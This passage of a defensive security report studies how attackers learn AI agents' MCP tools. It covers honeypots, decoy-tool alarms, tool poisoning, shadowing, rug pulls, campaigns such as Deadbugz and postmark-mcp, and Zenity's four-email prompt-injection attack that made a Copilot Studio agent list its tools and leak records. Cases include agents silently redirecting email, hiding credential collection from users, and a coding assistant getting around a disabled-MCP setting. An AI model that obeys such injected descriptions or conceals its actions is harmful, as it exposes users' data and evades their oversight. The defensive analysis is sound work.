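OffSeq took its entry from AlienVault OTX, a community for sharing threat data. Because the entry is only a summary, its figures deserve less weight than those in a full report. It also does not describe the decoy's tools or define exploitation. Security Arsenal's *AI Agent LLMjacking & QR Code Phishing* (2026) analyses the same OTX summary and, in a rule for detecting such attacks, cites a post by Beelzebub, a project that makes honeypot software. That post may be the original report, but neither OffSeq nor Security Arsenal names the researchers who ran the decoy.

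A better-documented experiment from the same months found nothing comparable. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) imitated 14 AI services, including one MCP server, for eight weeks at a single location. Their decoy replied with prewritten text and never ran anything visitors sent. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one request. No visitor made several tool calls in one session, and nobody used the bait credentials.

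The two results are compatible. Hammouchi and Lenzini call their null result "primarily a statement about the deployment, not about the world". They designed their MCP decoy for visitors who already held a credential, while the other decoy let anyone in. A capable attacker might also have noticed that the prewritten answers were fake.

### Attacks that need no tool list

Many attackers get into AI systems through software flaws and don't need a description of the tools. In August 2026 Wiz, which also conducted the cloud survey of open MCP servers, published *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a study of decoys that imitated popular AI programs. These programs included LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers and often stores the keys for all of them.

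LiteLLM lets a user test a connection to an MCP server before adding it. In vulnerable versions, the test starts whatever program the request specifies. Attackers used this feature to submit a malicious program disguised as an MCP server. In the case Wiz describes, the program installed cryptocurrency-mining software and then completed a valid MCP handshake, so the test seemed to succeed. The attack did not involve the victim's own tools.

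Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded the same method in 601 requests from three addresses. The program in those requests would have searched the machine for about 80 named settings that usually hold keys and then for passwords in cloud services. A second version appeared three days after the first and covered more cloud systems, so somebody was developing it.

Attackers in both studies did use a tool list, but to get data out. Their programs were built to put results in the description of a made-up tool, which the fake server would include in its reply. A defender who watches only for connections to unfamiliar addresses would miss this, because the stolen data leaves in an answer to the attacker's own request. Hammouchi and Lenzini therefore advise defenders to inspect the content of responses too.

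Attackers can also guess at an agent's tools. In a method Wiz calls blind prompt injection, the attacker sends an agent text telling it to run a command, without knowing whether the agent has a tool that can do so. If the command runs, the victim's machine contacts a server that the attacker controls, which confirms the guess. Some of these attacks ended with mining software on the machine. Wiz did not capture the prompts, and reconstructed their likely form from the commands that ran and from published techniques.

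Guessing works here because many agents have a tool for running commands, and a wrong guess does the attacker almost no harm. It would work less well against a tool as specific as the tent company's `issue_refund`.

Knowing the product helped the attackers in Wiz's study, as it had helped those at the Clawdbot decoy. On LiteLLM, some of them read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory, because no file on the disk contained it. They, or whoever wrote their software, must have known how LiteLLM works internally. In October 2026 the security company Sekoia reported that one attacker had also stolen credentials from a decoy for Flowise, a program for building AI agents, and had tried to misuse the decoy's agent.

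These studies can't show what share of attackers don't use tool lists, because the choice of decoy affects which attackers it attracts. A decoy that imitates a product with a known flaw attracts people who have an exploit for that flaw. Most of the programs that Wiz names are model gateways, agent builders and databases. An attacker who looks for open MCP servers and reads their tools would have little reason to visit them.

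### What would show that a list shaped an attack

The clearest evidence that attackers read the list would be a call that nobody could have made without it. A call to a tool named `run_command` would prove very little, because an attacker could guess that name. The operator of a decoy could instead give a tool an invented name, require an argument in an invented format, and publish both only in the list. A visitor who got both right on the first attempt must have read it.

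Even a correct tool call wouldn't show that the list affected the attacker's plan. Ordinary MCP client software requests the list automatically, so the request may not reflect a decision by the attacker. An operator could test the effect by running decoys that are identical except for their tools, with half advertising payroll records and half a weather service. If visitors stay longer at the payroll decoys and ask for salaries, the list has influenced both their choice of target and what they do there.

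Another group of decoys could refuse requests for the tool list but still accept tool calls. Comparing this group with the others would show how much attackers gain from reading the list, measured by how many succeed without it and how many more failed attempts they need.

None of these honeypot studies reports such a comparison, or a match between unusual advertised names and the calls that followed. The secrets-store lookups come closest, and a record of that decoy's tool names and each source's first calls might show whether its visitors relied on the list. Cobalt's *Building Honey-AI Part 1* describes a decoy that imitates a company's internal MCP server and records both discovery requests and tool calls, which could supply similar evidence. Hammouchi and Lenzini wrote in October 2026 that its results were not yet public.

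Decoys for model servers at least show that many visitors take an inventory and go no further. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on 14 decoys that ran for four weeks from late October and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were inventory checks, such as asking which models a server had, and only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to produce anything. That is close to the 4% at the MCP decoy, although the two figures measure different things. In both cases, counting every visitor as an attacker would greatly overstate how many try to use the system.

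### Decoy tools as an alarm

A defender can detect attackers by adding tools that no honest user needs. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* assumes an attacker has already broken into a developer's computer and can read the configuration file of the developer's AI agent to see which MCP servers it uses. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, adds a fake server to that file. Its tools appear to read company passwords and query a production database, and the server sends an alert whenever somebody uses it.

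Different events justify different levels of concern:

| Event | What it suggests | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Somebody found the entry and followed it | The developer's own agent connects when it starts |
| Request for the tool list | The visitor is finding out what the server offers | The developer's agent requests the list automatically |
| Tool call | The visitor wants what a particular tool offers | An employee or an agent tries the tool out of curiosity |
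| Use of a fake credential | The visitor believed the answer and acted on it | Hardly any |

A tool call is the most informative event inside the server, because the arguments can reveal which record, file or password the visitor wanted. Zeltser advises giving decoy tools specific names that sound like internal services, since a very general name looks like bait. Most calls return an access-denied message. The attacker takes this for a normal security control, but the defender already has the arguments. One tool instead returns a fake cloud credential, which the defender can set to trigger another alert when somebody tries it.

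*One for all the models out there!* (2026), by the security company Thinkst, announced a ready-made version in June. The user places a generated entry in a configuration file and chooses whether the alarm responds to any connection or only to a tool call. Thinkst recommends the first setting for organisations that don't use MCP, because any connection there is suspicious. It advises organisations that do use MCP to leave the entry disabled and set the alarm for tool calls.

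Disabling the entry can still leave false alarms. Thinkst tested a coding assistant in an organisation that had switched off MCP. The assistant read the configuration file anyway, wrote its own commands to contact the decoy and listed the tools. When the tester asked it to call one, it did. Thinkst presents this as an advantage, because the alarm can expose agents that get around a company's restrictions. But an alert may then come from the company's own assistant and not from an intruder.

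Beelzebub's *Securing AI Agents with Honeypots* describes decoy tools that detect when somebody is manipulating an agent. The developer gives the agent tools it would never use in its normal work, according to SkillsIndex's *mariocandela/beelzebub*. The tent company could add a tool that claims to export the details of every customer. Its support agent has no reason to call this tool while answering an email about one order, so a call would suggest that an email contained a prompt injection. The company could then stop the agent and look at the message.

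This version can catch an attacker who never contacts the MCP server directly. However, the model sees the decoy's description alongside the real ones and could call the decoy by mistake if it sounds too useful. The decoy still has to sound useful enough to tempt an attacker.

An attacker writes the arguments of a tool call, so an alert that includes them may contain text meant to attack the system that receives it. Zeltser advises cleaning the arguments before passing them to a chat channel or a security tool. A decoy tool gives no warning of an attacker who exploits a software flaw without calling any tools, or who reads the list and calls only the genuine ones. Neither Zeltser nor Thinkst reports how often these decoys have caught a real intruder.

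## Poisoned descriptions written for tools the victim already has

An attacker who publishes an MCP server writes its tool list and can wait for victims to connect. The server can't access the victim's other servers, but the model that reads its tool descriptions can. How much the attacker needs to know about those other servers depends on what they want to steal. One public demonstration used a description written for a particular messaging server, while later campaigns targeted files on nearly every developer's computer.

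### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on April 1 by the AI agent security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term "tool poisoning" and reported two tests on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The first test used a tool presented as a way to add two numbers. Following instructions in the tool's description, the agent read the user's SSH key, a file that lets a developer log in to other computers, and passed it to the tool in a spare argument. This attack needed only Cursor's own ability to read files.

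In the second test, a trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious one offered the addition tool, whose description now gave a false technical reason for changing the recipient of every email. When the user asked the agent to write to somebody, the email went to the attacker instead, and the agent didn't mention the change. Invariant calls it "tool shadowing" when the description of one tool changes how the model uses another. Beurer-Kellner, one of the two Invariant researchers, explains in a separate account that this works because most clients join the descriptions of all connected tools into a single prompt. The model then treats them all as instructions.

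Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) applied shadowing to a server that people used. The agent had access to whatsapp-mcp, a public server that connects an agent to the user's personal WhatsApp account, and to a malicious server whose only tool offered a fact of the day. That tool's poisoned description contained instructions for using the WhatsApp tools. The model was to send the user's next message to the attacker's number and attach chats that the agent had already loaded. The user only had to ask the agent to send a message. The stolen chats were sent through WhatsApp itself, and its encryption did not prevent the theft because the agent could read the messages.

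Cursor asked the user to approve the message, but the stolen text was far to the right, beyond the visible part of the line. The approval window showed an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting. A careful user might have questioned the number, but people who rely on a contact list know few numbers by heart.

Invariant reports that these attacks worked but doesn't say how many times it tried them. The demonstrations therefore show that shadowing is possible, but controlled experiments are a better guide to how often it succeeds.

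### What the attacker had to know

To write the WhatsApp description, Invariant had to know the name of the tool that sends messages and that the tool takes a recipient and a text. Invariant also had to know which tool lists the user's chats, because it wanted to steal that tool's results. Anyone could learn this by reading the server's public code, or by installing the server and requesting its tool list. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025), a programmer's commentary on the demonstration, names three of the server's tools, including `send_message`.

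The attacker also needed a victim who had installed whatsapp-mcp, and the public code doesn't show who has. But an attacker who doesn't care which users fall victim doesn't need to know this, and can publish the malicious tool and wait. The tool does nothing to users without the WhatsApp server, and the more popular that server is, the more victims the same description will reach.

An attacker has no such shortcut with a private tool such as the tent company's `find_order`. Invariant used exact names throughout, so its results don't show how well a vaguer description would have worked.

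Earlier attacks offer some evidence that attackers need such details. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security researcher's blog, describes exploits against ChatGPT, Zapier and Microsoft's Copilot that involved tool calls. All of them required the attacker to know which tools the agent could reach and how to invoke them, though this is one researcher's summary.

In Invariant's follow-up test of April 9, the attacker used no malicious server and instead sent the victim a WhatsApp message, which the agent read when it listed the user's chats. The text from the first attack failed when sent this way, so Invariant had to adapt it to the format in which the tool returns chats. The adapted message got the agent to leak the user's contacts. An input schema doesn't contain that format, but an attacker can learn it by running the public server with a test account, which isn't possible with a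 company's private tool.

Invariant found this version somewhat harder and suspects that models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. If so, an attacker gains more from writing a tool description than from sending the agent a message.

### Why the agent need not call the poisoned tool

The agent in the WhatsApp demonstration never called the fact-of-the-day tool. Trail of Bits calls this kind of attack "line jumping" because it takes effect before any check on tool calls.

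Line jumping also bypasses the separation that MCP is meant to provide between servers. The client prevents one server from sending requests to another, but the model can follow an instruction from the malicious server when it calls the trusted one. Invariant points out that isolating the malicious server's code doesn't help either, because that code does nothing harmful.

The user may still have to approve the call to the trusted tool. Trail of Bits considers this a weak safeguard, partly because many coding assistants let users turn approval off. People also tend to ask an assistant for help with things they don't know well, which makes it harder for them to notice a harmful addition.

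Some line-jumping attacks require no knowledge of the victim's tools because they target the conversation, which every chatbot user has. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a poisoned description that makes the model forward the whole conversation to the attacker once the user types an everyday phrase. An attacker who knew more about the victim could still make the attack more precise by choosing a trigger such as the name of an internal project, to collect only the conversations that mention it.

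Invariant's first recommendation was that clients show users the full tool description and make clear which parts the model sees. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, surveyed four popular clients and found two kinds of display. One lists every tool with its description and parameters. The other shows little more than the server's name and a switch to turn it on or off, so the user has no descriptions to review.

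Displaying the full description would expose crude shadowing, since the description of a fact-of-the-day tool shouldn't need to mention WhatsApp, but users would still miss instructions written in invisible characters. Embrace The Red hid instructions in a description using Unicode characters that don't appear on the screen. Claude read and followed them, while a user who inspected the description saw nothing unusual. Some MCP security scanners of the time also failed to detect the hidden text. A client therefore has to remove such characters or make them visible before anyone reviews a description.

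### Descriptions that change after approval

A user who checked Invariant's fact-of-the-day tool at installation would have found a harmless description. The server switched to the poisoned description the second time it started. Invariant calls this a rug pull. It reported that clients did not notify users when a description changed.

*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, explains why clients miss the change. Once a user has approved a tool, the client typically doesn't fetch the full definition again before each call and compare it with the one the user approved. If the tool's name and version stay the same, nothing prompts the client to ask for consent again. *MCP-38* still listed the lack of alerts about such changes as a weakness of current clients in March 2026.

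During the delay before its description changes, a malicious tool could also collect the names of the agent's other tools, as the fake code formatter did to GitHub Copilot. The attacker could then write the new description to fit those tools. Invariant's server did not collect names because the researchers already knew what the other server offered.

Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which the malicious tool's purpose makes the victim's other tools easy to guess. A finance team's agent can read company records and use Outlook. It sends suppliers' bank details to an outside server for checking. An update to that server changes the tool description that the model reads, but not the tool's name or summary. The agent now collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its next request to the server. The analyst who asked about a supplier gets a normal answer.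 The attacker has never seen the agent's tool list, but a customer of an invoice-checking service very probably has an agent that can read invoices.

Microsoft says it observed these techniques in 2026 against a growing range of company agents. It names no victim and gives no figures, so the finance example illustrates the method but does not document an actual theft.

The main defence against changed descriptions is fingerprinting. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash, a short code derived from the full text of the definition. It computes the hash again whenever the server sends the definition, and even a one-character edit changes the hash. Invariant recommended fingerprinting in its first notice.

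Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) presents mcp-context-protector, a working program based on the same principle that sits between the client and the server. It blocks a new server completely until the user has reviewed the server's general instructions, tool descriptions and notes on the tools' arguments, then saves the approved version. If a tool changes or a new one appears, the program withholds that tool from the model until the user approves it. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. A warning that arrived after the model had read the new text would come too late to prevent line jumping.

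*ETDI* proposes that providers sign their tool definitions so that clients can verify who wrote them. Signing would stop an outsider from altering a definition unnoticed, but a dishonest provider could still sign a malicious one, so the proposal also calls for renewed approval when a definition changes. Trail of Bits notes that signing requires the makers of clients and servers to change their software and manage keys, whereas its own program works with existing clients and servers.

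Asking users again helps only if they read what they approve, and honest changes are common. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), 32.5% of the tools in the servers' initial versions had changed by the latest version, and another 22.1% had been removed. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed silently, for example with a new description under the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's remote address had moved to a different host.

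Kraishan could not count changes to the tools themselves because the registry does not record tool definitions. A registry operator therefore has no history to check for a rug pull, and the client or a program running alongside it has to compare old and new definitions.

Users who are asked to approve every harmless edit will soon approve edits without reading them. Trail of Bits acknowledges this problem and suggests that organisations with frequently updated servers have security engineers review the changes centrally. That seems more realistic than expecting each employee to spot one malicious sentence among dozens of routine edits.

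### Deadbugz and the files that most developers have

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a real campaign whose author did not need to know the victims' tools. In 74 minutes on August 10, 2026, one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) to unrelated AI, MCP and developer-tool projects. Seventeen would have added a remote MCP server to the project's configuration, four referred to a hidden program on the user's computer, and two were submissions to directories or listings.

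The remote server offered to format and summarise text. It counted each client's tool calls and began returning different metadata after the third. The new metadata directed the agent to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, command history and the configuration of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It also directed the agent to hide this from the user. Pillar triggered the change with harmless requests and confirmed that the server's public source code worked the same way.

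A reviewer who connected, read the tool list and tried each of the two tools once would have seen only ordinary descriptions. The malicious text was in the code from the start, so the attacker did not have to publish an update later, and comparing published versions would not have revealed it.

Fogel recommends that clients fingerprint tool definitions at approval, tell the operator about any change, and require new approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions. To catch Deadbugz, a client would have to compare fingerprints every time it received the tool list, not only at installation. Even then it could miss part of the attack, because the server also delivered its instructions through MCP's prompt templates, which a fingerprint of the tool definitions does not cover.

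The attacker's only visible targeting was the choice of developer projects. Developers tend to keep keys and cloud credentials in standard places, and coding agents can usually read files, so the same text could work for all 23 projects. With this approach, the attacker needs almost none of the reconnaissance required to target a company's private tools. It also limits what the attacker can request in the description, although a stolen cloud credential may well give access to the databases behind those private tools.

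None of the 23 pull requests had been merged when Pillar reviewed them. Maintainers or the submitter had closed 19, and four were still open. Fogel reports no stolen credentials. Deadbugz therefore gives good evidence that somebody tried this method in public, but none that it works.

An earlier campaign installed its server more effectively. SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE* reports the security company Socket's findings on 19 malicious packages with names similar to legitimate ones on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software. In February 2026, these packages carried a worm that put a malicious MCP server in a hidden folder and added it to any of several AI coding assistants it found on the computer. The descriptions of the server's three tools contained instructions for the assistant to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and other common secrets. The attacker needed to know where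 assistants keep their settings, but not which tools the victim had connected.

The worm could already read many secrets itself, so the poisoned tools were an additional way to get them. They may also have helped hide its activity. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) examined 14 of the worm's behaviours and found only two that CrowdStrike could detect reliably enough to alert customers, because coding assistants and automated build systems do many of the same things. Neither CrowdStrike nor SC Media reports how many victims there were or whether an assistant ever followed the descriptions on a victim's computer. Socket thought the worm was probably still in development.

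### The postmark-mcp package

The best-known malicious MCP server carried out its attack through its code, not through a poisoned description. Postmark, a service companies use to send email, has an official MCP server. Somebody copied that server's code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, 15 versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled.

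Postmark confirmed this account and said it had nothing to do with the package. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to September 17. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, added an entry for it, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on September 26. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove copies already installed.

This attacker supplied the tool, so they didn't need to read anybody's tool list. Anyone who installs an email server will send email through it. The model also played no part in the theft, since it called the tool correctly and the tool's code made the extra copy.

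The usual defenses against tool poisoning would therefore have failed. Koi says that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so a user reading the description would have found nothing wrong, and the description's fingerprint would have stayed the same. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have protected existing users until they chose to update, when someone would have had to compare the code of the two versions to find the change.

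A client that checks only a server's version number can miss changes in how its tools behave. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical test calls to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. The behaviour of seven tools drifted, though every server's recorded version number stayed the same. Such drift is not necessarily malicious.

Koi estimated that the postmark-mcp theft sent the attacker between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, but it acknowledged it was guessing, and the true figure could easily be far lower. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed a fifth were in active use, and counted each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox puts the package's total downloads at 1,643, so 1,500 can't have been the weekly rate for long. Counting every active download as a separate organisation is even less reliable, because one developer may download a package many times.

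### How the cases compare

| Case | What the attacker had to know | Where to learn it | Status | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, April 2025 | Names and arguments of the WhatsApp tools | The public server's code or tool list | Demonstration | None outside the test |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | That users of an email tool send email | The purpose of the attacker's own tool | Real attack | Theft of emails; number unknown |
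| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Where assistants keep settings and developers keep keys | Public documentation | Real campaign | No figures for theft through the poisoned tools |
| Microsoft's finance example, June 2026 | That the agent could probably read invoices | The purpose of the attacker's own tool | Illustration of observed techniques | No named victim |
| Deadbugz, August 2026 | Where developers keep keys and credentials | Common knowledge among developers | Real campaign | None reported |

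Only the WhatsApp demonstration depended on the exact names and arguments of another server's tools, and those were available from a public server. The real attackers targeted data that almost any victim would have, as you would expect from people who want many victims for little effort. A description tailored to one company's private tools is useless against everyone else.

However, the public cases probably under-represent tailored attacks. Researchers found postmark-mcp, SANDWORM_MODE and Deadbugz in public packages and pull requests. A description written for a single company's agent might never appear in public.

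Searches of public servers have found few suspicious descriptions of any kind. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries and ran an analysis tool on those from four of them. They found 833 servers with exploitable flaws in their code, but only 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. Poisoned descriptions seem to be much rarer than ordinary programming mistakes. However, a server that shows its harmful text only after approval, or after a third call, could pass a check of its tool list.

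## Agents that describe their own tools when asked

An attacker can learn an agent's tools by messaging the agent, without contacting its MCP servers or planting a tool beside the others. The model has the tool list in its context and may repeat it in a reply. The best-documented case is a 2025 demonstration by Zenity, an AI agent security company. Its target was a customer-service agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code platform for making agents.

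### The Copilot Studio demonstration

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent read emails sent to a customer-service inbox, looked up each customer's earlier dealings with the firm, and forwarded the request to a suitable consultant. No employee had to approve any step. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a simplified copy of this agent that researchers built themselves, so the results don't come from McKinsey's own system.

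The copy had a file listing the employee responsible for each customer account, a tool for fetching records from Salesforce (a system in which companies keep customer data) and a tool for sending email. The attack had four steps, each of them an email to the agent's inbox:

1. The first email told the agent to reply with the names of its knowledge sources, meaning the files and databases it consults. The reply named the account file.
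2. The second asked for the tools in much the same way. The reply listed the email and Salesforce tools, along with an internal tool that Copilot Studio agents use to search their knowledge sources.
3. The third referred to the account file by name and asked for its contents. The agent sent all of it, about ten rows.
4. The fourth told the agent how to use the Salesforce tool and where to send the results. The reply contained dozens of customer records.

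All four emails were prompt injections, written to confuse the agent about its task, so the case doesn't show that the agent would have listed its tools for a customer who simply asked. The attack also depended on the email tool, which sent every answer to the attacker.

Zenity claimed more in its publicity than it demonstrated. Its press release (Zenity, 2025) says the agent leaked "entire CRM databases" (a CRM is a customer-records system), but the second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* shows only as many records as fitted into one email. Those records came from a Salesforce test environment, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. An attacker could presumably have sent more emails to get more records. In *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), Office 365 for IT Pros calls the report sobering, despite admitting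 an instinctive suspicion of such reports.

It is also unclear how much the first two emails helped. The account file's exact name would have been hard to guess, but the tool names were much more generic, and the model could already select the right tool for fetching customer records. An email asking for those records in ordinary words might have worked just as well. Zenity doesn't report trying the last two steps without the first two, so the demonstration shows that an attacker can obtain and use the names, but not that this is necessary.

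### Public agents on the internet

Customer-service agents that answer a company's inbox are easy to find because the company advertises the address. Other agents have a chat page that the company may never have meant strangers to see. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* reports that default settings made the web addresses of many Copilot Studio agents predictable, and that Zenity's researchers found tens of thousands of agents this way.

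Some agents required a login, and far fewer were open to exploration. Zenity Labs puts that number in the thousands. In an August 2025 press release, Zenity said that more than 3,000 agents "can reveal their internal tools", but it did not explain how it tested this. In one public agent, the researchers found a confidential document belonging to a Fortune 500 company.

Zenity Labs acknowledges that a publicly reachable agent is not necessarily vulnerable, since many companies want strangers to use their agents. Wiz's survey of open MCP servers estimated how many led to a sensitive system, but Zenity gives no such figure for agents. Most of the 3,000 agents it counted may therefore have little worth stealing.

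### Why closing the tool list is not enough

Suppose the tent company puts its MCP server behind a login. A stranger who requests the server's tool list now gets an error. But the company's support agent has a login, so any customer who emails it reaches a model that still has the list.

The company can't hide the tool descriptions from the model, which needs them to use the tools. In the typical agent described in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), the tool list is in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. The same prompt tells the model to be a helpful assistant, and listing its tools is the helpful response when a user asks what they are.

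A server can refuse every request that lacks a login token, but a model has no equivalent check. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, explain that a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool results as a single stream of text. Labels mark which is which, but the model has to learn through training to prioritise the developer's instructions, and that training can fail. The security organisation OWASP therefore advises developers that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret".

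### How often agents disclose their tools

*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) provides the most direct measurement. It tested the most popular custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT to which a builder has added instructions, files or tools. When the researchers simply asked for details of the tools and files, the GPTs disclosed all 40 custom tools and all 24 files they were asked about, including the tools' functions and parameters. The request worked equally well when the researchers put it in a document that the GPT read.

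A model can invent a plausible tool list, so a detailed answer may still be wrong. Wu and colleagues checked for this by rebuilding some of the GPTs with contents they knew and repeating the requests. The answers matched what they had put in.

The builders' written instructions were slightly better protected, but 80.2% of the popular GPTs still revealed them on a simple request. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) found higher rates, between 88.5% and 95.3% depending on the category, in a much larger collection. These instructions often explain how to use the GPT's tools, so anyone who obtains them may also get the tool names.

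Custom GPTs are often hobby projects, but professional products also disclose their instructions. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disclosed its system prompt when asked. They compared the answer from one of Claude Code's specialised subagents with a prompt recovered from the product's published software, and the two matched closely. Anyone could have obtained that prompt from the software, so disclosing it did Anthropic little harm.

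An attacker may not need to ask a well-known product about its tools. Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of system prompts from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, which include details of how the products' tools are connected. No such collection would cover the tent company's support agent.

### Whether instructions to keep quiet hold

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal its tools. Three studies tested instructions of this kind, though they protected different things:

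| Study | What the model had to protect | Result without the instruction | Result with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Names and details of custom tools | 100% of requests succeeded | 7.4% of direct requests and 22.2% of those placed in outside content succeeded |
| Zheng and colleagues | A whole system prompt | Similarity of 0.719 to the real prompt | 0.676 with a simple instruction, 0.587 with a detailed one |
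| Serpa and colleagues | A random 16-character code | Not tested | 296 of 346 models revealed it at least once |

Wu and colleagues got the best result with an instruction that let the GPT talk about its functions in general terms but not give names or specific details. They tested it on rebuilt copies, and the percentages are consistent with 2 and 6 successes out of 27, so a few different answers would have changed them noticeably. They also used only their basic request here, although they had tried a dozen more elaborate methods against the written instructions, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more than 7.4% of the time.

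In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the average similarity score between the extracted text and the original prompt by only 6.0%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the score was slightly higher with the instruction. A longer instruction describing known extraction methods reduced the average by 18.4%. The score measures closeness in meaning, so a score of 0.587 doesn't mean that 58.7% of the prompt leaked. A vague summary of what an assistant does could score fairly well without naming any tools.

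The test by Serpa and colleagues is the most recent, and it was much harder to pass. An AI agent steered by a researcher kept trying different approaches, and a model counted as leaking if any one of them succeeded. The 50 models that did not leak include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 leaked the code. The researchers could not test another 17 models in the catalogue. A company that runs its agent on an older or cheaper model to save money may therefore get much weaker protection. The 50 models could still leak under methods that the researchers did not try.

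A model that can keep a random code secret may not be able to keep its tool list private. It can do its work without ever mentioning the code, but it has to use its tools, explain what it did with them and tell the user when one fails. None of the three studies tested whether the newest models could keep a tool list private while doing this.

Training has made models more obedient to developers. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank, and its score for following the developer over the user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. But in its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that one of the new models had become worse on tests that included attempts to extract a secret from the system prompt, and promised to fix it.

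How the request reaches the agent also matters. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in August 2026 but on 3.77% of those hidden in material such as emails and web pages. The same model was among the 50 that kept the code secret, but that test used only direct messages. OpenAI's rates cover attacks in its own test environments and don't measure how often a model lists its tools. Still, they suggest that an agent like Zenity's, which acts on email from strangers, faces attacks that are harder to resist.

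### What users need to know

An agent that refuses to discuss its abilities is harder to use. A customer who wants to return one of two tents needs to know if the agent can refund part of an order or if they should ask for a person. Without an answer, the customer may agree to something that the agent then carries out differently.

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that secrecy makes agents less effective. The experiment required customer-service agents to use a tool for private reasoning before they acted. In retail tasks, all three models tested did worse with this requirement, and GPT-5's success rate fell from 74.8% to 69.6%. In one example, the agent without the reasoning tool told the customer that the system could cancel only a whole order, not a single item. Results for airline and telephone support were mixed. The experiment changed how the agents reasoned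 and didn't directly order them to withhold information, so it can't establish how much secrecy alone would reduce their success rate.

An employee who approves an agent's actions has to know what each tool does. Invariant Labs recommended showing users full tool descriptions as a defence against poisoned ones, and hiding the descriptions from that employee would remove the defence. The customers and strangers who write to the tent company's agent don't approve its refunds, so they don't need the same detail. The company can show employees the complete list on a settings page and have the agent give outsiders only a general account.

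The tent company's customers can manage without most of what the tool list contains:

| Information | Use to a customer | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send email | Shows what to ask for | Shows that the agent can reach customer data and move money |
| The names `find_order` and `issue_refund` | None | Lets injected text refer to the exact tools |
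| The input schemas | Only the format of the customer's own order number | Show what the server accepts |
| Refunds above 100 euros need a manager | Explains a delay | Suggests a limit worth testing |

The first row is the hardest to keep from an attacker and the most useful for choosing a target. A company that withholds exact tool names still reveals that its agent is worth attacking. Withholding them forces the attacker to rely on the model to match a vague request to the right tool, but models are good at that.

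Wu and colleagues' instruction drew the line in about the right place, between general functions and specific names. They did not measure whether such instructions make a GPT less useful, leaving that to later work. Some developers see no need for secrecy. Zheng and colleagues note that xAI published the system prompt of its Grok chatbot, which lets users check the model's rules. Publishing the prompt is an easier choice for a public chatbot than for an agent whose instructions describe a company's internal systems.

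### What Microsoft changed

Zenity reported the Copilot Studio attack to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, issued a fix on April 24, rated the problem critical and paid Zenity $8,000. The emails from the demonstration no longer work. Microsoft didn't describe the fix, but Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that it is mainly a filter that recognises prompt injections before they reach the agent. Zenity Labs considers this kind of attack still possible because an attacker can word the same request in many other ways. Tenable, another security company, later got a test agent in Copilot Studio to break its core instruction and disclose several customers' records.

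Microsoft also stopped making Copilot Studio agents public by default, so builders now have to turn off the login requirement to make one public. Microsoft (2026) lists further controls, including limits on sharing an agent and automatic warnings when a builder designs or publishes one. These measures reduce the number of agents exposed by accident, but they don't protect an agent that a company has made public on purpose.

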